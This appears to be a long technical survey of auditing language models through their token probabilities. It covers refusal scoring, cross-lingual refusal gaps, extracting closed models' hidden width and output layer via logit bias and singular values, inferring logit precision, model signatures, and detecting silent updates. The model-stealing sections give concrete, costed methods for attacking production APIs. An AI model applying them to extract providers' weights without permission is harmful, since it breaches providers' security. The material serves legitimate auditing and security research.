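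A list of English openings will also miss refusals in other languages, so a low margin there could mean either that the list is wrong or that the model really is less likely to refuse. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the average difference between the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests in English, then measured how much of that difference reappeared in each other language. It was under 10% in nearly every combination of model and language, although Swahili reached about 27% in Llama. These measurements of hidden states don't show how often the models refused or which words they used.

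Scoring whole phrases instead of single tokens reduces ambiguity but favors shorter phrases, because each added token lowers a phrase's probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.05 and a six-token refusal has token probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and then 0.95 four times. Their first tokens are equally likely, but the refusal has a logprob of −3.31 and "Sure" has −3.00. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects, because the later words of a stock phrase are easy to predict. The refusal then scores −0.55 per token, while "Sure" still scores −3.00.

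Adding up the probabilities of several phrases can also count the same probability twice. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* lists both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". Every response that starts with the longer phrase also starts with the shorter one, so the total isn't strictly a probability and could exceed 1. An auditor can prevent this by removing any phrase that begins with another phrase on the list.

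A developer could remove most of the guesswork by training the model to begin every response with a special marker, either for refusing or for responding, as *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes. The probability of the refusal marker then serves as a direct score for refusal, whatever words follow. One version has five refusal markers, each for a different reason to refuse. The marker makes the matching kind of response very likely but doesn't guarantee it, so an auditor would still have to check the text.

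### Asking the model to choose

An outsider can also avoid the problem of openings by making the model pick from fixed options and comparing the options' probabilities, but this format can change whether the model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They first asked Llama-3.1-8B each question ten times without the options, and it refused some questions in most of the runs. When they restored the options and told it to reply with a letter, it almost never refused, even on those questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as the others.

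The instruction to give a letter caused most of the effect, lowering the probability of a refusal opening. When the researchers disabled the ten attention heads (components of the network) that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, and that of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65. If the probability lost by the correct letter had spread proportionally over all other tokens, the refusal opening would have risen only to about 0.012, so choosing a letter seems to suppress refusal in this model. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

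Asking a model directly whether it would refuse a request can instead overstate how often it refuses. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) put this question to LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text, and read the probabilities of the two options. They asked twice with the labels swapped, to cancel out any preference for one label. The model said it would refuse slightly more often than it did refuse when responding to requests, and the gap grew when the researchers added defences against misuse.

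They also ranked the defences by how often the model refused harmful requests, once based on its choices and once on its actual responses. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59. Counting a choice as a refusal only when its probability was above 0.7, instead of 0.5, raised the correlation to 0.64. Long and colleagues caution that they haven't validated the method as a measure of the model's real tendency to refuse.

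### When a response is neither a refusal nor a full answer

The margin assumes that a model either refuses or answers, and OpenAI largely trained its earlier models to do one or the other. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

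For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which grades the content of the response instead of the decision to refuse. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the reward is h × s. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6.

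This makes the opening less informative. GPT-5's response to the request that o3 had answered begins with "Sorry" and withholds the figures, but then recommends safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. Another response might begin with "Here" and give the same general advice without the figures. The margin would put these two responses on opposite sides of the line, although the user would learn much the same from both.

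Yuan and colleagues also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious requests, safe-completion training left safety about the same but raised the average helpfulness of safe responses by more than one point on a four-point scale, where a flat refusal scores 1. Comparing refusal openings could miss much of that improvement.

The opening of an unsafe response also doesn't show how dangerous the response is. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Measuring such differences requires grading the whole response.

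### What researchers have measured on closed models

The studies above that score refusals by token probabilities all used open models. A literature search found no study that set out to measure refusals through a closed model's logprobs. The closest is the small yes-or-no test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. That paper studies a different behaviour, whether AI agents act on information they aren't authorised to use, such as an outdated note in an email task.

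The researchers showed each model a task and asked whether the context supported a proposed action. The score, ln P(yes) − ln P(no), has the same form as the refusal margin. They then removed the unauthorised information and measured the absolute change in the score. They had already used open models to select one group of cases where this information seemed to matter a lot and another where it seemed to matter little. For GPT-4o-mini, the average change was 3.69 in the first group and 2.98 in the second. For GPT-4o, the averages were 1.41 and 1.45, so the change in score didn't separate the groups.

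The test shows that a customer could compute such a score on these two closed models, but it provides no evidence about refusals. Even for the subject tested, the score worked on only one of the two models. The other closed services the researchers tried either rejected requests for logprobs or returned none they could use. To study refusals directly, researchers would have to repeat Habibi and colleagues' check on a closed model by collecting full responses, labelling them and testing whether the margin ranks the requests correctly.

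Such a study would also have to allow for separate filters, whose decisions don't appear in the model's logprobs. Howard and colleagues describe a type that scores the response token by token and can stop it midway. If such a filter stops a response, the first tokens may show a clearly negative margin even though the user never receives a complete answer. An auditor therefore has to record blocked requests separately from the model's own refusals.

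Text-only tests, which researchers have run on closed models, measure the combined behavior of a model and its filters. Rager and colleagues aimed to list all the topics a model refuses to discuss, without knowing them in advance. They first tried their method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data cover 36 topics. The method found 30 or 31 of them (the paper gives both figures) within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. They also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, which refused requests about weapons, fraud and violations of privacy but not about protests.

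Rager and colleagues also used the text-based method to test a DeepSeek-R1-70B model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. They found that a compressed version of the retrained model still refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version discussed. Perplexity's API was running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

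This kind of search finds topics but locates the line only roughly. Rager and colleagues test each topic with a few requests, usually six, and count it as refused if the model turns down at least half of them. If a model refuses half of all possible requests on a topic, the refusal rate in a random sample of six has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A refusal margin for each request could show which ones were close to the line, if the auditor had first checked the openings against that model's full responses.

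## How do a few probabilities reveal the width of a hidden layer?

A refusal margin comes from a single output, but comparing thousands of outputs from the same model reveals its hidden dimension d, also called its width. All the outputs pass through the same last layer, and d limits which lists of logprobs that layer can produce. In 2024, researchers used this limit to measure the width of several closed OpenAI models.

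### Every output combines the same d columns

The logits are Wh, where h is the hidden vector with d entries and W is a matrix with d columns and v rows, one for each token. Wh is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one entry of h. A new prompt changes the entries of h but not the columns of W, so all the model's lists of logits lie in a d-dimensional subspace of a v-dimensional space, just as all points on a flat sheet of paper lie in a plane within a three-dimensional room. Finlayson and colleagues call this subspace the model's image. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the image has about 4% of the dimensions of the full space.

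Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. In 2018, Yang and colleagues described how it prevents a narrow model from representing every possible pattern of probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the bottleneck also distorts the signals a model learns from.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens, "Sorry", "Sure", "That" and "Here", and a hidden vector of two numbers, h = (a, b). If the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), the four logits are a, b, a + 2b and 2a + b. The table covers three prompts, with hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

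| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "That" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, logits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt 2, logits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 3, logits | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 1, logprobs | −1.63 | −2.63 | −1.63 | −0.63 |
| Prompt 2, logprobs | −2.63 | −1.63 | −0.63 | −1.63 |
| Prompt 3, logprobs | −2.82 | −2.82 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Prompt 1, centred | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, centred | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
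| Prompt 3, centred | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The logits for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, so they add no new direction. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of these two lists.

The logprobs don't add up in the same way. Summing those for prompts 1 and 2 gives −4.25, −4.25, −2.25 and −2.25, each 1.43 lower than the corresponding logprob for prompt 3. This is because softmax subtracts a constant that depends on the logits, here 2.63 for each of prompts 1 and 2 and 3.82 for prompt 3. Changing that constant shifts all the logprobs equally, usually in a direction that the columns of W don't span. Raw logprobs can therefore have d + 1 independent directions.

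Centring removes the extra direction. The outsider subtracts each list's average from every value in it, which cancels any constant shared by all tokens. In the table, the centred values for prompt 3 are again the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2.

### Counting directions with singular values

An outsider can count the directions by putting the centred outputs in a matrix, one column per prompt, and computing its singular values. Each singular value measures how far the outputs extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The number of singular values above zero, called the rank, is the number of independent directions. For the three centred outputs in the table, the singular values are 2.45, 1.41 and 0, so d = 2. The raw logprobs give 6.32, 1.41 and 0.64, which would wrongly suggest a width of 3.

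*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) proves that the rank of the logits can't exceed d, the width of the hidden layer. The rank equals d if the columns of W, the matrix that turns hidden vectors into logits, are independent and the hidden vectors vary in all d directions. An outsider needs more than d outputs to measure the width, because n outputs can't show more than n directions. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values stopped growing after about 2,048 outputs.

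Rounding makes the remaining singular values small instead of exactly zero, so Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On five of six open models, this gave the true width or came within one of it. On GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. The model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions at ordinary precision, and the last dozen or so of the 768 that appeared at higher precision were very weak. The method therefore counts the directions a model detectably uses, which can be fewer than its width.

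The outsider needs logprobs for the same set of more than d tokens in every output, where d is the hidden layer's width, but doesn't need the whole vocabulary. A top-20 list is too short, because 20 tokens can show at most 20 directions, however many prompts the outsider tries. For a width of 4,096, the outsider needs more than 4,096 logprobs from each of more than 4,096 outputs, or about 17 million numbers. The provider may reveal only a few at a time, but the outsider can collect them over many queries.

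### Rebuilding the full list with logit bias

Top-k lists show different tokens after different prompts, so they don't fill such a matrix by themselves. Logit bias once let users fill in the missing entries. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already proposed using logit bias to rebuild a model's full distribution.

Suppose the toy model's API returns only the top two logprobs. After prompt 1, the user sees "Here" at −0.63 but not "Sure". The user repeats the request with 10 added to the logit of "Sure". The API now returns "Sure" at −0.0006 and "Here" at −8.0006. "Sure" is 8 above "Here" with a bias of 10, so it is 2 below "Here" without the bias. Its original logprob is −0.63 − 2 = −2.63, as in the table.

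In general, if R is the most likely token, B the bias added to token i, and y the logprobs returned after the bias, then:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Both logprobs come from the same call, so the constant that softmax subtracts cancels. R takes one place in the top-k list, so each call recovers k − 1 tokens, and covering all v tokens takes v/(k − 1) calls. With 100,000 tokens and k = 5, that is 25,000 calls. Finlayson and colleagues also derived a 20,000-call method, but it subtracts nearly equal numbers, so rounding errors dominate the result.

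Identical calls to OpenAI's API returned randomly varying results, so Finlayson and colleagues treated the API as returning one of several versions of each output. They left two tokens unbiased in every call and used the gap between the two tokens' logprobs to identify the version. With four versions, the estimate rises to about 133,000 calls per full list.

Once an outsider knows the image, they need fewer API calls to recover each later output. In the toy model, the centred values always have the form (−b, −a, b, a), so any three logprobs determine a, b and the fourth logprob. For a model of width 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 calls per new output. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the same property to compress full distributions without loss, as a step towards recovering hidden prompts.

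Hiding the logprobs slows the reconstruction but doesn't prevent it if users can still set logit biases. A user can raise a token's bias until that token is chosen, and the bias needed gives the gap between its logit and that of the token that would otherwise rank first. In tests, Carlini and colleagues' best method without logprobs took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five logprobs.

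### What the 2024 measurements found

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden-layer widths of five of its closed models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct. They reduced the number of calls by forcing the model to repeat one token, so that a single call returned logprobs at several positions. The table lists each width with the cost of measuring it and of recovering the whole output layer.

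| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of width | Cost of output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the output layer only for Ada and Babbage, for $16 in total. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the method.

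Carlini and colleagues also found that Ada and Babbage use LayerNorm. Most language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer. LayerNorm, one common method, first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one direction, and then usually adds a fixed vector that restores it. RMSNorm, the main alternative, skips the subtraction. Subtracting the average output from all the outputs cancels the fixed vector, so the rank falls by one under LayerNorm but not under RMSNorm. The rank fell in both models.

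Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a slightly later version of GPT-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found a drop in the singular values between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They proposed a width of 4,096 instead, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and because errors in collecting the outputs would add false directions. About 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

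The argument from powers of two is weak because several models have widths that aren't powers of two. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, the open GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the original LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. The other argument requires more than 8% of the outputs to be corrupt, which is possible because the collection process was complicated and the API's responses varied. But a width of 4,608 fits the measurement without assuming any corruption, and it is plausible because it is 36 × 128, the only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650.

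More outputs could help decide between widths of 4,096 and 4,608. If errors created the extra directions at a steady rate, another 1,000 outputs should move the drop by about 84 positions, whereas the drop would not move if the true width were 4,608. On the published evidence, 4,608 is at least as likely as 4,096.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the model uses about 7 billion parameters (learned numbers) for each token, since most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. They added that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Width is therefore a poor guide to total size unless the outsider knows what kind of model it is. In a later study by Ellis, Wang and colleagues, the open models with a width of 4,096 have between 7.3 and 9.65 billion parameters, but those with a width of 2,048 range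 from 1.24 billion to 30.5 billion.

### Why "up to symmetries", and why only one layer

Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layer only "up to symmetries", meaning that many different matrices would produce the same outputs. Let G be any invertible d × d matrix, which is one whose effect another matrix, G⁻¹, can undo. Replacing W by WG and h by G⁻¹h leaves the logits unchanged:

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

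In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving a leaves the four logits unchanged. The singular value calculation returns WG for some unknown matrix G, which for Babbage has 2,048², or about 4.2 million, entries. To check their result, Carlini and colleagues found the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the actual weights. The typical remaining error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

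They also prove that outputs alone can't determine W exactly in the usual architectures. Normalization restricts the hidden vectors enough that, in theory, an outsider could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection. That would roughly halve the number of unknowns, but they had no efficient algorithm for doing this.

Adding the same row of numbers to every row of W also leaves the logprobs unchanged, because it shifts all the logits equally. Chen and Gong used the rounding leak mentioned earlier to recover this missing part too. They extracted the complete 512-by-64 output layer of a small open model, although still only up to an unknown G.

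The method works only on the last layer because it relies on the outputs being weighted sums of fixed columns. Earlier layers contain nonlinear functions, whose outputs don't combine that way. In a web article also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers write that even a single nonlinearity would break the method. The outsider also knows the hidden vectors only up to G, so the previous layer's output is uncertain.

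Related work suggests that models have simple structure beyond the last layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's logits across many different texts and continuations and finds that a low-rank matrix approximates them well. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) give an efficient algorithm for learning any model with this property by querying its logits. Their guarantee is theoretical and covers reproducing the model's probabilities, which doesn't require recovering the weights of its inner layers.

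### Measuring width from one logprob at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an API that has no logit bias or top-k list and returns only the token the model chose and that token's logprob. The paper's method, NightVision, estimates the width from these logprobs, then uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters.

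The user can no longer choose which logprobs to see, so the method samples each prompt repeatedly and records whichever ones come up. This would take far too long with most prompts, because a few tokens have nearly all the probability. Ellis and colleagues therefore spread the probability over more tokens by using prompts of five random characters, drawn from alphabets, emoji and other symbols, and by raising the temperature to 2. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at temperature 1 and 14% at temperature 2. For a prompt with a more predictable continuation, the figures were 95% and 34%.

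The researchers put the results in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. They then repeatedly delete the row or column with the most gaps until no gaps remain. The columns left over represent tokens that appeared after every remaining prompt, and there must be more than d of them.

This takes an enormous number of samples. In the ideal case, all v tokens are equally likely, the user has D prompts and samples each N times, and the expected number of tokens that appear after every prompt is:

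v(1 − (1 − 1/v)ᴺ)ᴰ

With 100,000 tokens and 5,000 prompts, half a million samples per prompt would almost certainly leave no token that appears in the samples for every prompt. A million samples per prompt would leave about 80,000 such tokens. The deletion step relaxes this requirement by discarding difficult prompts, but the experiments still used 20,000 prompts and up to a million samples of each. That comes to up to 20 billion calls for one model, which would take about 230 days at 1,000 calls per second.

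Even then, the singular values fade gradually instead of dropping sharply. Ellis and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the bend in the curve and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo-3 7B, whose width is 4,096, it searched between positions 3,585 and 4,730. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width, it searched between 1,655 and 3,077 and missed the true value, because the samples hadn't revealed enough of that model's directions.

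Across 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For a model with a width of 4,096, a 23% error would mean an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, but about 40% in a comparison limited to larger models. Commercial models are usually large, so their average error may be higher than 23%.

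The user can also roughly estimate the model's size from its response times. For long prompts, response time grows roughly in proportion to Lℓ²d, where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the prompt length and d is the hidden width. Given an estimate of d and timings from known models, the user can solve for L. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average when the width estimate was accurate.

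The table compares the cost of the methods for estimating width. The figure for NightVision is based on a price of $1 per million tokens. In practice, NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters.

| Method | What the API must provide | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Top-5 logprobs and logit bias | Exact width of five closed models | $1 to $800 per model |
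| Finlayson and colleagues | Top-k logprobs and logit bias | 4,600 to 4,650 for one closed model | $512 to $2,724 for the full image (estimate) |
| NightVision | Logprob of the sampled token | 23% average error on 32 open models | More than $200,000 per model |

The largest experiments used about 800 billion tokens, or $800,000 at the same price. Ellis and colleagues estimate that their method costs 12 to 190 times as much as Carlini and colleagues' method. But that comparison uses a slower version of the Carlini method, which recovers one logprob per query, and assumes it would cover the whole vocabulary. The version that Carlini and colleagues ran on OpenAI's models recovers four logprobs per query and only has to cover more tokens than the hidden layer's width, so the actual cost ratio is much higher.

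The researchers tested NightVision only on open models they ran themselves. A commercial provider could notice billions of requests of random characters, and random variation in its system would add noise. They also turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. With hidden reasoning, two logprobs for the same prompt could follow different hidden text, so they wouldn't belong in the same row of the table.

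### Reading the number format from 20 logprobs

One call is also enough to infer which number format a model's logits had before softmax, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. Computers store numbers in formats of different precision, and a low-precision format can represent relatively few values. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent at most 65,536, while FP32, a 32-bit format, can represent about 4 billion.

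The logprobs usually arrive in FP32, which hides the original format of the logits. Each of the 20 logprobs is a logit minus the same constant w. If the logits were in BF16, adding w back to every logprob should give a value BF16 can represent. The program tries each such value as the first token's logit, which fixes w, and checks whether adding w to the other 19 logprobs also gives BF16 values.

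*Precision extraction*, the researchers' web account, gives an example in which two of the logprobs are −1.012399 and −2.371774. Adding w = 3.137399 gives 2.125 and 0.765625, which are both exact BF16 values, and the other tokens in the example fit too. A wrong format is unlikely to pass this test. The researchers estimate that a BF16 value has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting an 8-bit format, so the chance that 20 values all fit is about 1 in 10³⁰.

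The test was run on 100 prompts for each of ten closed models. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models appeared to use FP32 logits, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions appeared to use BF16. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts gave the same result.

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones, because the program reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. It would report FP32 even for a model with BF16 logits if the provider rescaled them in FP32 before softmax. The test covers only the logits, so the weights may be in another format.

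This makes the test less useful to a safety auditor. Compression can affect refusals, as Rager and colleagues found with Perplexity's model, but a provider could compress the weights and still compute the logits in the same format. The test would then detect no change.

### What width and image reveal about safety training

A model's width can't be used to tell what it refuses, since safety training normally leaves the width unchanged. The output layer's weights, W, contain more information than the width, but an outsider recovers only WG, and the unknown matrix G hides some of that information. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) computes the singular values of an open model's W to study how the model organises its vocabulary, without running the model. The same analysis of WG would give misleading results, because G can stretch some directions and shrink others. If an outsider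 could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, WG would have the same singular values as W. Even then, the analysis would cover only the output layer, and much of the computation that decides a refusal happens in earlier layers.

The image is more useful as an identifier, because two models with the same width almost always have different images. An outsider who has recorded a model's image can therefore check whether a new output belongs to it. For example, the toy model couldn't produce a centred output of (0, −1, 0.5, 0.5), because the third value in its outputs must be the negative of the first. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. An output from one version fitted that version's image but not those of the versions just before and after. The check needs more than d logprobs from the output, because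 a shorter list will generally fit any image of that width.

Someone who knows the image can also fake a match by adjusting another model's output until it fits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter test. Normalization gives the hidden vectors a fixed length, so they lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse inside the image. The researchers altered outputs from four open models to fit each other's images. Checking the outputs against the models' ellipses still identified the right model every time, and it also distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the version saved just before it.

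Faking that signature by known methods requires working out the ellipse from the model's outputs, and the computation needed grows with the sixth power of the width. The researchers did this for a model with a width of 64, but a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much computation. An outside auditor would have to do the same calculation, so in practice the provider would need to share the ellipse with someone it trusts.

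Both signatures identify the network's final layer, W. If a company changed a model's refusals by retraining only the earlier layers, W would stay the same, and the new model's outputs would still lie in the image of W.

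## Can an outsider tell that a model has been retrained?

A company can retrain or replace the model behind an API without changing its name. An outsider may want to know whether the model has changed, what kind of change the company made, or which earlier model a new one descends from. Detecting a change is by far the easiest of these tasks and can cost less than a dollar a year. Showing that the company changed the safety training is much harder, because many other changes also affect the token probabilities.

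### Reading the kind of update from logits and image

Finlayson and colleagues propose comparing a model's logits and its image (the subspace that contains all its outputs) before and after a suspected update. Retraining only the layers before the output layer changes the logits but not the image.

In the four-token toy model, every centred output had the form (−b, −a, b, a). Suppose retraining the earlier layers moves prompt 1 from h = (1, 0) to h = (0.5, 0.2). Its centred output changes from (0, −1, 0, 1) to (−0.2, −0.5, 0.2, 0.5), which still has that form. If retraining instead changes the row of W for "Sorry" from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the centred output for prompt 1 becomes (0.75, −1.25, −0.25, 0.75), which doesn't have that form.

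The table gives their interpretation of each combination and the evidence for it.

| Logits | Image | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update | Reasoning only |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or retraining of only part of the model | Reasoning only |
| Changed | Low-rank change | LoRA update | Conjecture, with no efficient algorithm |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning | Test on saved versions of a small open model |

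The last row is based on the earlier test of saved versions of Pythia-70m. Those versions came from pretraining, which normally changes all the weights, so the test shows that the image is sensitive to training. The test didn't include a fine-tuned model or a closed one.

The LoRA row assumes that the company applies LoRA to the output layer. LoRA then replaces W with W + AB, where A has only r columns and B only r rows, often with r = 8. Any hidden vector that B maps to zero gives the same logits as before, so the old and new images share at least d − r dimensions, or 4,088 for a width of 4,096 and r = 8. In principle, an outsider could pool outputs from before and after the update and count their independent directions. They would find at most 4,104 after such an update, but up to 8,192 if the two images were unrelated. Finlayson and colleagues instead suggest splitting each set of outputs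 into an output layer and hidden vectors, but leave finding an efficient method to future work.

Developers often apply LoRA only to the attention layers, which come before the output layer. This leaves the image unchanged, so the update looks like a new hidden prompt. The "no update" row is also incomplete, because a company can tighten a separate filter without changing the model's logits or image.

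Comparing images is also expensive, since the outsider needs thousands of full outputs each time. Regular monitoring requires something cheaper.

### Detecting a change with a one-letter prompt

Chauvin and colleagues test only whether a model's probabilities have changed. Their method, logprob tracking, has five steps:

1. The auditor sends the prompt "x", requests one token of output, and records the top-k logprobs.
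2. The auditor repeats the request N times, because logprobs vary between identical calls, and later collects another N lists.
3. If a token is missing from a list, the auditor gives it the lowest logprob in that list, since its true logprob can't be higher.
4. The auditor averages each token's logprob within each period. The test statistic S is the absolute difference between the two averages, averaged over all tokens.
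5. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the 2N lists into two random groups and recalculates S. The share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value. This is called a permutation test.

Suppose the auditor collects three lists in each period, and the lists contain two tokens.

| | Logprobs of "It" | Average | Logprobs of "You" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −1.20, −1.24, −1.16 | −1.20 |
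| After | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58 | −0.60 | −1.00, −1.04, −0.96 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so S = 0.15. There are 20 ways to split six lists into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the values from the two periods don't overlap. With ten lists per period there are 184,756 possible splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

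A single-letter prompt such as "x" can reveal an update because most updates change weights that the model uses for every prompt. In Chauvin and colleagues' tests, prompts of about 33 tokens detected changes only slightly better than a single letter did. The auditor therefore doesn't need to guess what the company changed, but the result doesn't show what changed either.

### How small a change can it detect?

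Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure sensitivity. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in total. They fine-tuned some versions, with or without LoRA, on 1 to 512 examples. In others, they added random noise to the weights or pruned the model by setting some weights to zero.

Logprob tracking has been compared with two methods that need only text. One, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), audits an API by testing statistically whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. In this comparison, it used 25 prompts and 50-token answers. The other asks 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a common multiple-choice benchmark, and checks whether the model's accuracy on each question has changed.

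| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The AUROC measures how well each method's score separates altered models from unaltered ones. The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall difference between them is uncertain. Logprob tracking had a clearer advantage on small changes. It reliably detected pruning of 1 in 1,024 weights, while the algebra questions required pruning of 1 in 16 and model equality testing required pruning of half.

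The annual cost of $0.14 covers one request an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The benchmark used ten requests from each period, so an auditor would need ten hours to collect a complete new sample at that rate. Sending all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, still far less than the alternatives.

LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three methods. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA. Even 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as a single ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank restriction, which prevents LoRA from making most of the changes that ordinary fine-tuning would make.

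The benchmark may exaggerate this weakness because it used the same very small learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for both kinds of fine-tuning. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect safety training during fine-tuning, used LoRA of the same rank with a learning rate at least 100 times higher. A commercial LoRA update at that higher rate would probably be easier to detect.

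### Results on commercial APIs

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They couldn't check most alarms against a known answer, so they used a much stricter rule than in the benchmark. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 requests and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

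This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which customers often use through a hosting company. The published weights don't change, so users might expect these models to stay the same. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one every four years per endpoint. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about one every eleven months per endpoint.

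None of the 37 changes occurred on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI itself. At the average rate for all providers, those endpoints would have had about six. This is good evidence that OpenAI made few large changes to them, but the strict rule could have missed the kind of small updates that the benchmark test detects. The method flagged a change to OpenAI's GPT-4o hosted on Azure.

The causes are mostly unknown. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case, on the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) changed and the weights did not.

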